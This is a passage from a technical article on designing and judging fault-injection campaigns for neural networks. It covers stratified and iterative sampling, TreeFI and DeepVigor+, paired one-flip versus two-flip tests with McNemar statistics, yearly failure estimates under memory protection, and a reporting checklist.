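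Layers differ much less. In ViT-Tiny, the measured rates of the twelve main blocks ranged from 1.79% to 4.29%. If blocks typically differ from the average by about one percentage point, the second sum is less than 1% of the total. Dividing a campaign by layer therefore hardly improves the overall estimate, though it is useful for learning about the layers.

Zuev points out two drawbacks of Neyman allocation. It requires σ for each stratum, which is usually unknown before the campaign, and no single allocation is best for several measurements at once. For example, an allocation that works well for counting NaNs may work badly for counting small losses of accuracy.

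Neyman allocation also optimises only the overall rate. For comparing strata, the teaching notes *Stratified Sampling* suggest the same number of samples in each, at the cost of a less precise overall estimate. Junker suggests calculating what an important small stratum needs on its own and increasing its sample to that number, which slightly improves the overall estimate as well. (His version of the optimal allocation formula leaves out the strata's sizes, so it is correct only when they are equal.)

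Ranking layers or bit positions requires extra caution because it involves many comparisons. If two layers each have a margin of 0.19 points, the margin for the difference between them is 0.27 points. With separate 99% intervals for 20 layers, there is about an 82% chance that all the intervals contain the true rates. With 640 combinations of layer and bit position, about six intervals will miss the true rate on average. A simple correction for 95% confidence in all 20 layers at once is to use z = 3.02 instead of 1.96.

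A layer's share of all failures depends on its number of weights as well as its failure rate. The first layer of ResNet-20 holds 0.16% of the weights, so even if its failure rate were ten times the average, it would account for only 1.6% of all failures. It might still be worth protecting, since protecting 432 weights adds little overhead.

### Stopping when the margin is small enough

The iterative method of Ruospo and colleagues (2025), described earlier for a whole network, also works for each stratum separately. Each stratum gets more batches of injections until its calculated margin of error reaches the target.

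An earlier iterative method, developed for the LEON3 processor, halves the target margin each time. Ruospo and colleagues instead choose the next target from the current failure rate P̂, the current margin Ê and the goal g:

next margin = g + 4(Ê/3 − g)·P̂(1−P̂)

If Ê/3 is at or below the goal g, the next target is g. Otherwise, the target is close to g when P̂ is near 0 or 1, because few extra injections are needed, and it is a third of the current margin when P̂ is 0.5. This avoids both unnecessary rounds and batches that overshoot the goal.

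The table gives the injections needed to estimate a rate for every layer at 99% confidence:

| Network and margin | One step, p = 0.5 | Data-aware | Iterative, halving | Iterative, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 1 point | 307,650 | 201,079 | 19,708 | 15,416 |
| ResNet-20, 0.1 points | 8,877,535 | 1,933,997 | 1,177,447 | 1,102,509 |
| ResNet-20, 0.01 points | 16,989,188 | 11,497,921 | 14,000,886 | 13,963,231 |
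| MobileNetV2, 1 point | 838,988 | 778,951 | 42,785 | 41,891 |

In the first row, the new rule needs 95% fewer injections than the one-step design, but only 22% fewer than halving. In the other rows, it needs at most 6% fewer than halving.

The comparison with the data-aware design is less fair, because that design also controls the error margin for each bit position within a layer. For MobileNetV2, the 2025 paper lists 14,894,400 injections for the one-step method and reports a saving of 99.71%. The 14,894,400 injections are the count for the data-unaware design, which samples every bit position separately. Compared with the 838,988 injections of the layer-wise design, the saving is 95.0%.

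Iteration helps little when a layer has few possible faults and the target margin is very small. Ruospo and colleagues compared two MobileNetV2 layers with similar failure rates, using a target margin of 0.01 points. In the layer with 55,296 possible faults, every method had to inject about 99.4% of them. In the layer with 26,214,400, the one-step method needed 86% and the new iterative rule about 24%.

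They also estimated a rate for each of the 32 bit positions in ResNet-20, with a goal of 1 point. This took 35,198 injections instead of 516,496. Only bit 30 needed more than one batch, because the failure rates for the other positions were zero or close to zero.

At such low rates, a batch without failures can end the sampling too early. For a goal of 1 point, the method happens to be safe. The first batch has about 665 injections, and if none causes a failure, the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval ends at 0.8%. For a goal of 0.1 points, the first batch has about 1,849 injections. If none causes a failure, sampling stops even though the interval extends to 0.29%, nearly three times the goal. It is safer to continue until the Clopper–Pearson interval itself is narrow enough, which for this goal would take 5,296 injections without a failure.

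Checking the results repeatedly gives more chances to stop on a misleadingly low estimate. If a plan allows up to four checks, using a 99.75% interval at each one keeps the overall confidence at 99% or more but takes about 38% more injections. Ruospo and colleagues repeated most of their experiments ten times, which is too few to confirm a 99% confidence level. Even if the true level were only 90%, all ten intervals would contain the true rate 35% of the time.

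The dataset *Robustness assessment through iterative statistical fault injection* (2018) contains exhaustive results for the LEON3 processor and a simulation of stopping after a fixed time. Stopping this way doesn't favour lucky results as long as harmful and harmless injections take equally long, but it doesn't guarantee any particular margin of error.

### Grouping weights by value

TreeFI, by Bires and colleagues, groups faults by weight value as well as by layer and bit position, because the same flip can shrink one weight and enlarge another. For bit 26 in FP32, it separates weights of ordinary size at a magnitude of 1/128.

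TreeFI finds such lines automatically. For each layer and bit position, it fits a regression tree, which repeatedly splits a range at the point that best separates different outcomes. The outcome here is the numerical change in the weight, so this step needs no injections. In the experiments, the trees had at most about 15 intervals each.

TreeFI then gives each interval a risk score between 0 and 1, which replaces the unknown failure rate in Neyman allocation:

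r = 1/(1 + e^(−s(d−β))), with β = log₁₀(γ·largest value in the layer)

Here d is the average logarithm of the change, s controls how sharply the score rises, and γ sets the change at which the score reaches 0.5. In the weight experiments, γ was 20, so the score is 0.5 when a flip typically changes a weight by 20 times the layer's largest value. After the injections, TreeFI averages the measured failure rates, with each interval counted in proportion to its share of the weights. A wrong score can therefore waste injections or leave too few in an interval, but it isn't used directly in the estimate.

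For weight faults, with a target margin of 1 point at 99% confidence, Bires and colleagues report these numbers of injections:

| Network | Layers tested | Data-aware | Iterative | TreeFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | All | 753,050 | 1,043,629 | 79,426 |
| RepVGG-A0 | 10 | 1,108,540 | 1,560,584 | 62,063 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 6 | 310,446 | 694,557 | 48,465 |

On ResNet8, TreeFI took an hour and a half, while the data-aware method took about 15 hours and the iterative one 20. The savings were smaller than for activation faults, and Bires and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower range of weight values.

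The iterative method needed more injections than the data-aware one in Bires and colleagues' tests, but far fewer in Ruospo and colleagues' tests. The results differ because Bires and colleagues estimated a rate for every bit position in every layer, so the iterative method had to run a full first batch on each combination, including the many that turned out to be harmless.

The size of TreeFI's advantage also depends on how the data-aware method is set up. Ruospo and colleagues' version needed 207,837 injections for the 20 layers of ResNet-20, while Bires and colleagues' version needed 753,050 for ResNet8, which has far fewer layers. The number of weights can't explain the gap, because it hardly affects sample sizes. The gap may come from how the two versions treat extreme distances, since each additional bit position with a p near 0.5 can add thousands of injections per layer.

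### Guesses that hide failures

Both the data-aware method and TreeFI use fewer injections by assuming in advance that some faults are harmless. If the assumption is wrong, the campaign may be too small to reveal it. The data-aware rule sets p = 0 for the bit position with the smallest average change, so the formula assigns it no injections.

In the earlier example with three strata, Neyman allocation gives the sign and mantissa bits 189 injections, based on an assumed failure rate of 0.01%. If their true rate were 1%, there would be a 15% chance of seeing no failures. In that case, the overall estimate would typically be about 0.75 percentage points too low, three times the planned margin of 0.25 points. Proportional allocation would put 750 injections in this stratum and almost certainly find at least one failure.

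The assumption was mostly right for ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2. Exhaustive testing found no failures from bits 0 to 19 in ResNet-20 or from bits 0 to 22 in MobileNetV2. Ruospo and colleagues cite earlier work for the broader claim that sign and mantissa faults never cause wrong predictions. But their own ResNet-20 results show no failures only up to bit 19, three positions below the top of the mantissa, so a rule based on one network may not hold for another.

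It is also risky to assume that a fault always causes a failure. A flip in bit 30 typically changes a weight by a factor of about 10³⁸, so its TreeFI score is almost 1. The allocation formula therefore assigns it almost no injections, unless the software sets a minimum. Yet in the vision transformers, about one in eight such flips did no harm.

Bires and colleagues tried 88 combinations of s and γ on ResNet8's activations and compared the results with exhaustive testing. All the combinations with s up to 3 stayed within the 1-point target, and their recommended s of 2 is in that range. Only three combinations with s of 16 or more met the target, which shows the danger of overconfident scores.

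Setting a minimum number of injections for every stratum limits the error a bad guess can cause. If 299 injections in a stratum produce no failures, its failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. Using 299 as the minimum would take 9,568 injections for 32 bit positions across a whole network, but 191,360 for every bit position in each of 20 layers, so it may be necessary to group similar bits or layers. When strata contain few failures, the usual margin of error for the combined estimate is unreliable. Cukier and colleagues developed confidence limits for stratified campaigns that avoid the normal approximation, as well as Bayesian alternatives.

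Bires and colleagues tested TreeFI against exhaustive results for activations, but for weights they compared it only with the data-aware and iterative methods. This is a weak check because those methods also produce estimates. The iterative method is the better comparison because it starts with p = 0.5 everywhere, while TreeFI and the data-aware method both inject few faults where the numerical change is small.

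The largest average difference between TreeFI and either method was 0.0437 points, but when most rates are zero, the average can be small even if some errors are large. If that average covers 32 bit positions, a difference of 1.4 points in bit 30 alone would produce it. Testing every fault in a few small strata is a better check. In a layer with 432 weights, testing one bit position in every weight takes only 432 injections.

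### Estimating failure rates with fewer simulations

Ahmadilivani and colleagues' DeepVigor+ combines simulation with calculation to avoid running the network for every bit flip. A flipped weight in a convolutional layer, the main type of layer in many image classifiers, disturbs one channel of the layer's output. DeepVigor+ approximates the possible disturbances as powers of two and runs the network to find how large a disturbance must be to change each image's classification. It then calculates what share of flips would produce a disturbance at least that large.

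When it sampled 10% of the channels, the method needed 59 to 96 times fewer simulations than data-aware sampling for weight faults. The analysis took two to nine minutes per network on one A100 GPU.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. Ahmadilivani and colleagues analysed all the channels in six networks, then tested every weight fault in 15% of the channels. The average error for each network was between 0.82 and 0.98 points, which is large compared with failure rates of around 1%. They describe this as meeting the usual 1-point target, but an average error isn't a margin at a stated confidence level. Some of the error comes from assuming that very large disturbances always change the classification, and running more injections wouldn't remove that part.

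DeepVigor+ covers single flips in the convolutional layers of FP32 image classifiers, so it would need a new error model for two flips. Its score for a whole network gives every layer equal weight, but a random flip is more likely to hit a larger layer, so the score is not the failure rate for a random flip. Picking the tensor first biases an estimate for the same reason.

*Estimating Vulnerability of All Model Parameters in DNN*, by Zhang, Itsuji and colleagues, trains a model on a small number of injections to predict how vulnerable every weight is. They report using 1/3,490 of the computation of conventional fault injection. These predictions can help engineers decide where to inject faults or add protection, but estimating a failure rate with a stated margin of error still requires a random sample.

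## Comparing one flip with two: a worked campaign

In this hypothetical example, a team wants to compare the one-flip and two-flip models on an image classifier with 5.5 million FP32 weights, or 176 million bits. It uses the same test images and the same definition of failure for both. A one-flip injection inverts one bit drawn uniformly from the whole network, and a two-flip injection inverts two bits drawn the same way. The two bits almost always lie in different weights.

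Bhaduri and colleagues measured a one-flip failure rate, p₁, of 2.93% for ViT-Tiny. The doubling rule predicts a two-flip rate, p₂, of 5.77%. Each injection takes two seconds.

### Detecting the difference

A test at the 5% level reports a difference in 5% of campaigns when none exists. Its power is the probability of detecting a difference that does exist, and the team wants 90%. The manual page for Stata's *power twoproportions*, a command in a statistics package, gives the formula for two independent samples. With these targets, the number of injections per model is:

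n = [1.960·√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 1.282·√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₂−p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The number 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and 1.282 from the 90% power. The result is 1,080 injections per fault model, or 2,160 in total, which take 72 minutes. The team should expect about 32 failures with one flip and 62 with two.

A rougher version shows what drives the number. When failures are rare, the variance of a single outcome is about p₁ for one flip and 2p₁ for two, which adds up to 3p₁. The difference to detect is about p₁, and (1.960 + 1.282)² is 10.5. So:

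n ≈ 10.5 × 3p₁/p₁² = 31.5/p₁

A network with a one-flip failure rate of 2% would need about 1,580 injections per model, and one with a rate of 0.1% would need about 31,500. Guessing too high a failure rate therefore makes the study too small.

Stata's default is 80% power, which would cut the sample to 807 per model, but the campaign would then miss a real doubling one time in five. At 90% power, an optional correction for failures coming in whole numbers raises the sample from 1,080 to 1,149 per model.

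### Testing the same flip twice

The team can avoid most of these injections by pairing them. It flips one random bit and runs the network, then flips a second random bit without restoring the first and runs the network again. It then restores both bits and starts a new pair.

With independent samples, three random flips affect the comparison, one in the single-flip sample and two in the other. Each adds about p₁ to the variance. In a pair, both runs share the first flip, so a harmful first flip normally makes both fail and does not affect the difference. Only the second flip adds variance, which falls from about 3p₁ to about p₁. The required number falls in proportion, from 31.5/p₁ to 10.5/p₁.

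A pair is discordant if its two runs have different outcomes. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which deals with medical tests, the share of discordant pairs must lie between |p₂−p₁| and p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. For this network, the range is 2.84% to 8.37%. The upper end applies if the outcomes of the two runs are independent. The lower end applies if a second flip never corrects a failure caused by the first, which is nearly true for flips in separate weights.

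The exact formula, from Stata's *power pairedproportions*, uses the discordant share d:

n = [1.960·√d + 1.282·√(d − (p₂−p₁)²)]² / (p₂−p₁)²

With d at 2.84%, this gives 366 pairs, or 732 injections, about a third of the 2,160 needed with independent samples. If the second flip repaired one in ten of the networks that the first had broken, and p₂ stayed the same, the team would need 442 pairs.

The saving depends on how strongly the two outcomes in a pair are correlated. In a Stata example with 100 pairs, the power rises from 35% to 87% as the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.8. In this campaign, the correlation would be about 0.70.

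### Analysing the pairs

A typical result would look like this:

| | Two flips: failure | Two flips: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| First flip alone: failure | 11 | 0 |
| First flip alone: no failure | 10 | 345 |

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If A pairs fail only with two flips and B pairs fail only with one, the test statistic is:

χ² = (A − B)²/(A + B)

For 10 and 0, χ² is 10 and the p-value is 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if both models had the same failure rate. An ordinary two-sample test would be wrong for these data because it assumes the two sets of runs are independent.

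McNemar's test relies on a normal approximation, but only about ten of the 366 pairs are discordant. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* cites a textbook rule that the exact binomial distribution should be used when there are fewer than about 20 discordant pairs. If the second flip made no difference overall, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all ten going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.0020.

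Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact test because it is too conservative. They calculated each version's false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, using a target rate of 5%. The exact test's rate barely exceeded 3%. The ordinary McNemar test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, reaching at most 5.37%. They recommend the mid-p test, a compromise that subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its rate never exceeded 5%, and it had almost as much power as the ordinary test.

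The choice matters when there are very few discordant pairs. If all of them fail only with two flips, the p-values are:

| Discordant pairs | Ordinary McNemar | Exact | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

The mid-p test is the best choice here. It needs five discordant pairs in the same direction to reach significance, and a campaign of 366 pairs would produce at least that many about 98% of the time. The sample-size formula, which is also a normal approximation, therefore slightly overestimates the number of pairs needed for this network.

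Ten discordant pairs can show that a second flip adds failures, but they are too few to estimate precisely how many. The 95% Wilson interval for 10 out of 366 is 1.5% to 5.0%, so the second flip might add anywhere from half as many failures as the first causes to well over one and a half times as many.

### Testing the doubling rule

Showing that p₂ is larger than p₁ does not confirm the doubling rule, since a ratio of 1.5 or 3 would pass the same test. The team has to test whether p₂ differs from 2p₁ − p₁². The natural statistic is the gap between the measured two-flip rate and the rate that the rule predicts from the measured one-flip rate:

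gap = p̂₂ − (2p̂₁ − p̂₁²)

With n injections per model, its variance is about:

[p₂(1−p₂) + 4(1−p₁)²·p₁(1−p₁)]/n

The factor of 4 appears because an error in p̂₁ has almost twice the effect on the prediction, and the variance squares it.

A 15% departure is a sensible target because, in Huang and colleagues' published averages for one language model, the accuracy loss from two flips was 15% larger than twice the loss from one. In the worked campaign, a 15% departure would raise p₂ from 5.77% to 6.64%. Detecting this 0.87-point gap with 90% power takes about 23,000 injections per fault model, or nearly 26 hours in total.

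Standard software can underestimate the number of injections needed. SAS's *The POWER Procedure* describes the Farrington–Manning test, which compares the difference between two rates with a fixed value other than zero. Entering the predicted difference of 2.84 points as that value would give about 12,000 injections per model. This is roughly half of what the team needs, because the test treats the prediction as fixed, although it depends on p₁, which the campaign has to measure.

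Pairing helps even more here if the team runs each flip alone as well as both together. Under the doubling rule, two flips together should cause a failure exactly when at least one of them does so alone. The team counts the sets of three runs that break this pattern, so chance variation in the number of harmful bits drawn no longer matters. If all the exceptions go in one direction, detecting a 15% departure from the rule takes about 1,210 sets.

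| Goal | Design | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that two flips fail more often | Independent samples | 2,160 | 72 minutes |
| Detect that two flips fail more often | First flip, then both | 732 | 24 minutes |
| Detect a 15% departure from doubling | Independent samples | 46,000 | 26 hours |
| Detect a 15% departure from doubling | Each flip alone, then both | 3,630 | 2 hours |

The most likely outcome for flips in separate weights is no exceptions. If 1,210 sets produce none, then at 95% confidence at most 0.25% of pairs are exceptions, and p₂ differs from the prediction by at most about 4% of its value. The same design works for two flips in one weight, where it would directly reveal cases such as the FP16 weight that a second flip returns to a moderate size.

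Both paired designs need a network that always gives the same output for the same input and weights. Otherwise, the analysis would count random changes between runs as discordant pairs or exceptions.

### From failure rates to failures per year

To estimate risk, multiply the failure rate for each type of fault by how often that fault happens, and add up the results:

failures per year = Σ (events of each type per year) × (failure rate for that type)

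Schirmeier and colleagues calculated an average soft-error rate from field studies of older memory. At that rate, 176 million bits would have 10 events per billion hours. A single device would average one event in more than 11,000 years, but a million devices running the network all year would have about 88 in total.

The calculation also requires the share of events that flip two bits. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) assumes, based on simulated upsets, that 33% of particle strikes flip more than one bit, always in consecutive positions. In the paper's model, more than half of these multi-bit strikes flip at least three bits, but the worked example treats them all as pairs in the same memory word. That gives 59 single flips and 29 pairs a year.

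The predicted p₂ of 5.77% is still reasonable for these pairs, although their bits are adjacent. In FP32, two of every 32 adjacent pairs include the top exponent bit, about the same share as for two random flips.

| Memory | Silent failures from single flips | Silent failures from pairs | Total silent failures | Programs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0 |
| SECDED, double errors trapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
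| Single flips corrected, pairs unnoticed | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |

Without protection, pairs are a third of the events but cause half of the failures, because a pair is twice as likely as a single flip to cause one. Correcting all single flips therefore removes only half of the failures. If the correction code also flips a healthy bit whenever a pair occurs, the network receives three wrong bits. The failure rate per pair then rises to about 8.5%, and the total rises from 1.7 to 2.5 failures a year.

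SECDED eliminates silent failures in this example, but it stops 29 programs a year. About 27 of those stops are caused by two-bit flips that would have done no harm, because the memory controller has no information about which bits matter to the network. This trade benefits a system that must never give a wrong answer, but it may not suit one that must never stop. The example leaves out strikes that flip three or more bits, some of which would get past SECDED.

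The result depends heavily on the assumption that one strike causes both flips. If flips were independent, the million devices would have only about 0.004 pairs a year, even if nobody reloaded the network all year, and these would cause one failure in roughly 4,500 years. Schirmeier and colleagues point out that in their short test program, single faults would still outnumber independent pairs by more than 10,000 to one if the error rate were a billion times higher. The 33% share could also be too high because memory that interleaves its words turns many multi-cell strikes into single flips in several words.

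The number of failures per year also doesn't measure how long each failure lasts. Reloading the network daily would limit the average failure to half a day but wouldn't change how many occur.

### Comparing networks of different sizes

A network with more bits receives more flips, so it can fail more often even if each flip is no more likely to cause a failure. Schirmeier and colleagues describe three mistakes in fault-injection studies of ordinary programs, the most serious of which is ignoring this effect.

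The first mistake, unweighted result accounting, is to test one fault from each group of equivalent faults without weighting the result by the group's size. The second, biased sampling, is to draw groups with equal probability even though they differ in size, much like picking the tensor first in a neural network.

The third mistake is to compare programs by the percentage of faults that cause no failure. Schirmeier and colleagues tested the program SYNC2 with and without protection by checksums and duplicated data. Protection raised the share of harmless faults from 87.07% to 98.76%, but the number of faults that caused a failure also rose, from 85.5 million to 502 million. The protected program ran 32 times longer and used nearly twice as much memory, so it had 61 times as many possible faults. By the count of failures, protection made the program almost six times as likely to fail.

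To compare two systems, they multiply each failure rate by the number of possible faults:

ratio = (N₂ × failures₂/injections₂) / (N₁ × failures₁/injections₁)

Bhaduri and colleagues correctly report no statistically significant difference between the failure rates of their two vision transformers. Yet the ratio is 4.3, with a 99% range of about 3.6 to 5.0, because ViT-Small has nearly four times as many bits. The exact value is also uncertain because the two networks did different tasks and had different definitions of failure. Besides drops beyond a set tolerance, any accuracy below 50% for ViT-Tiny or 40% for ViT-Small counted as a failure.

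In this calculation, N must be the number of faults, not the number of weights. Using the number of weights barely changes a sample size, but here it makes the number of harmful faults in an FP32 network 32 times too small. The error cancels when comparing two FP32 networks, but not when comparing an FP32 network with an INT8 one.

Raw failure counts are unsuitable for this comparison, because they depend on how many injections the researchers chose to make.

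### A checklist for reporting or judging a campaign

The worked example omits a basic check that the injected errors are really bit flips. Random noise of the same overall size is not a substitute. Mubarik and colleagues compared bit flips with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise of equal variance and found the flips 28 to 40 decibels worse, a factor of roughly 600 to 10,000 in power. They conclude that the damage depends on which part of the number an error hits.

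Readers often can't check a comparison from published averages alone, such as the mean accuracies that Huang and colleagues reported for one and two flips. A file listing every fault and its outcome would let readers calculate confidence intervals and do most of the other checks.

| What to state or look for | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| The memory's protection, and which errors get past it | Measuring damage from errors that the hardware would correct or trap |
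| The number of flips, and whether the second lies in the same weight, the same memory word or anywhere | Treating different two-flip models as one |
| The number format, and which layers and bits the campaign includes | Reading a rate for exponent bits as a rate for all bits |
| The number of possible faults, counted in bits or pairs of bits | Understating the number of harmful faults by counting weights |
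| The probability of drawing each fault | Hitting small tensors far too often |
| A definition of failure and a test set, both fixed in advance | Choosing a threshold that gives the preferred result |
| A fault-free run repeated before and after the campaign | Counting random variation or leftover flips as fault effects |
| What counts as one trial | Treating 1,000 images under one fault as 1,000 independent injections |
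| The number of failures and injections, with the type of interval | Reporting zero failures in five tests as a rate of 0% ± 0 |
| The rule for stopping | Ending the campaign early because the first batch happened to contain no failures |
| For paired runs, the number of discordant pairs in each direction | Hiding rescues, or relying on an approximate test with four or five pairs |
| The exact hypothesis tested | Presenting "two flips are worse than one" as proof of doubling |
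| The total number of stored bits and the rate of each type of event | Calling a network safer because its failure rate per flip is lower |
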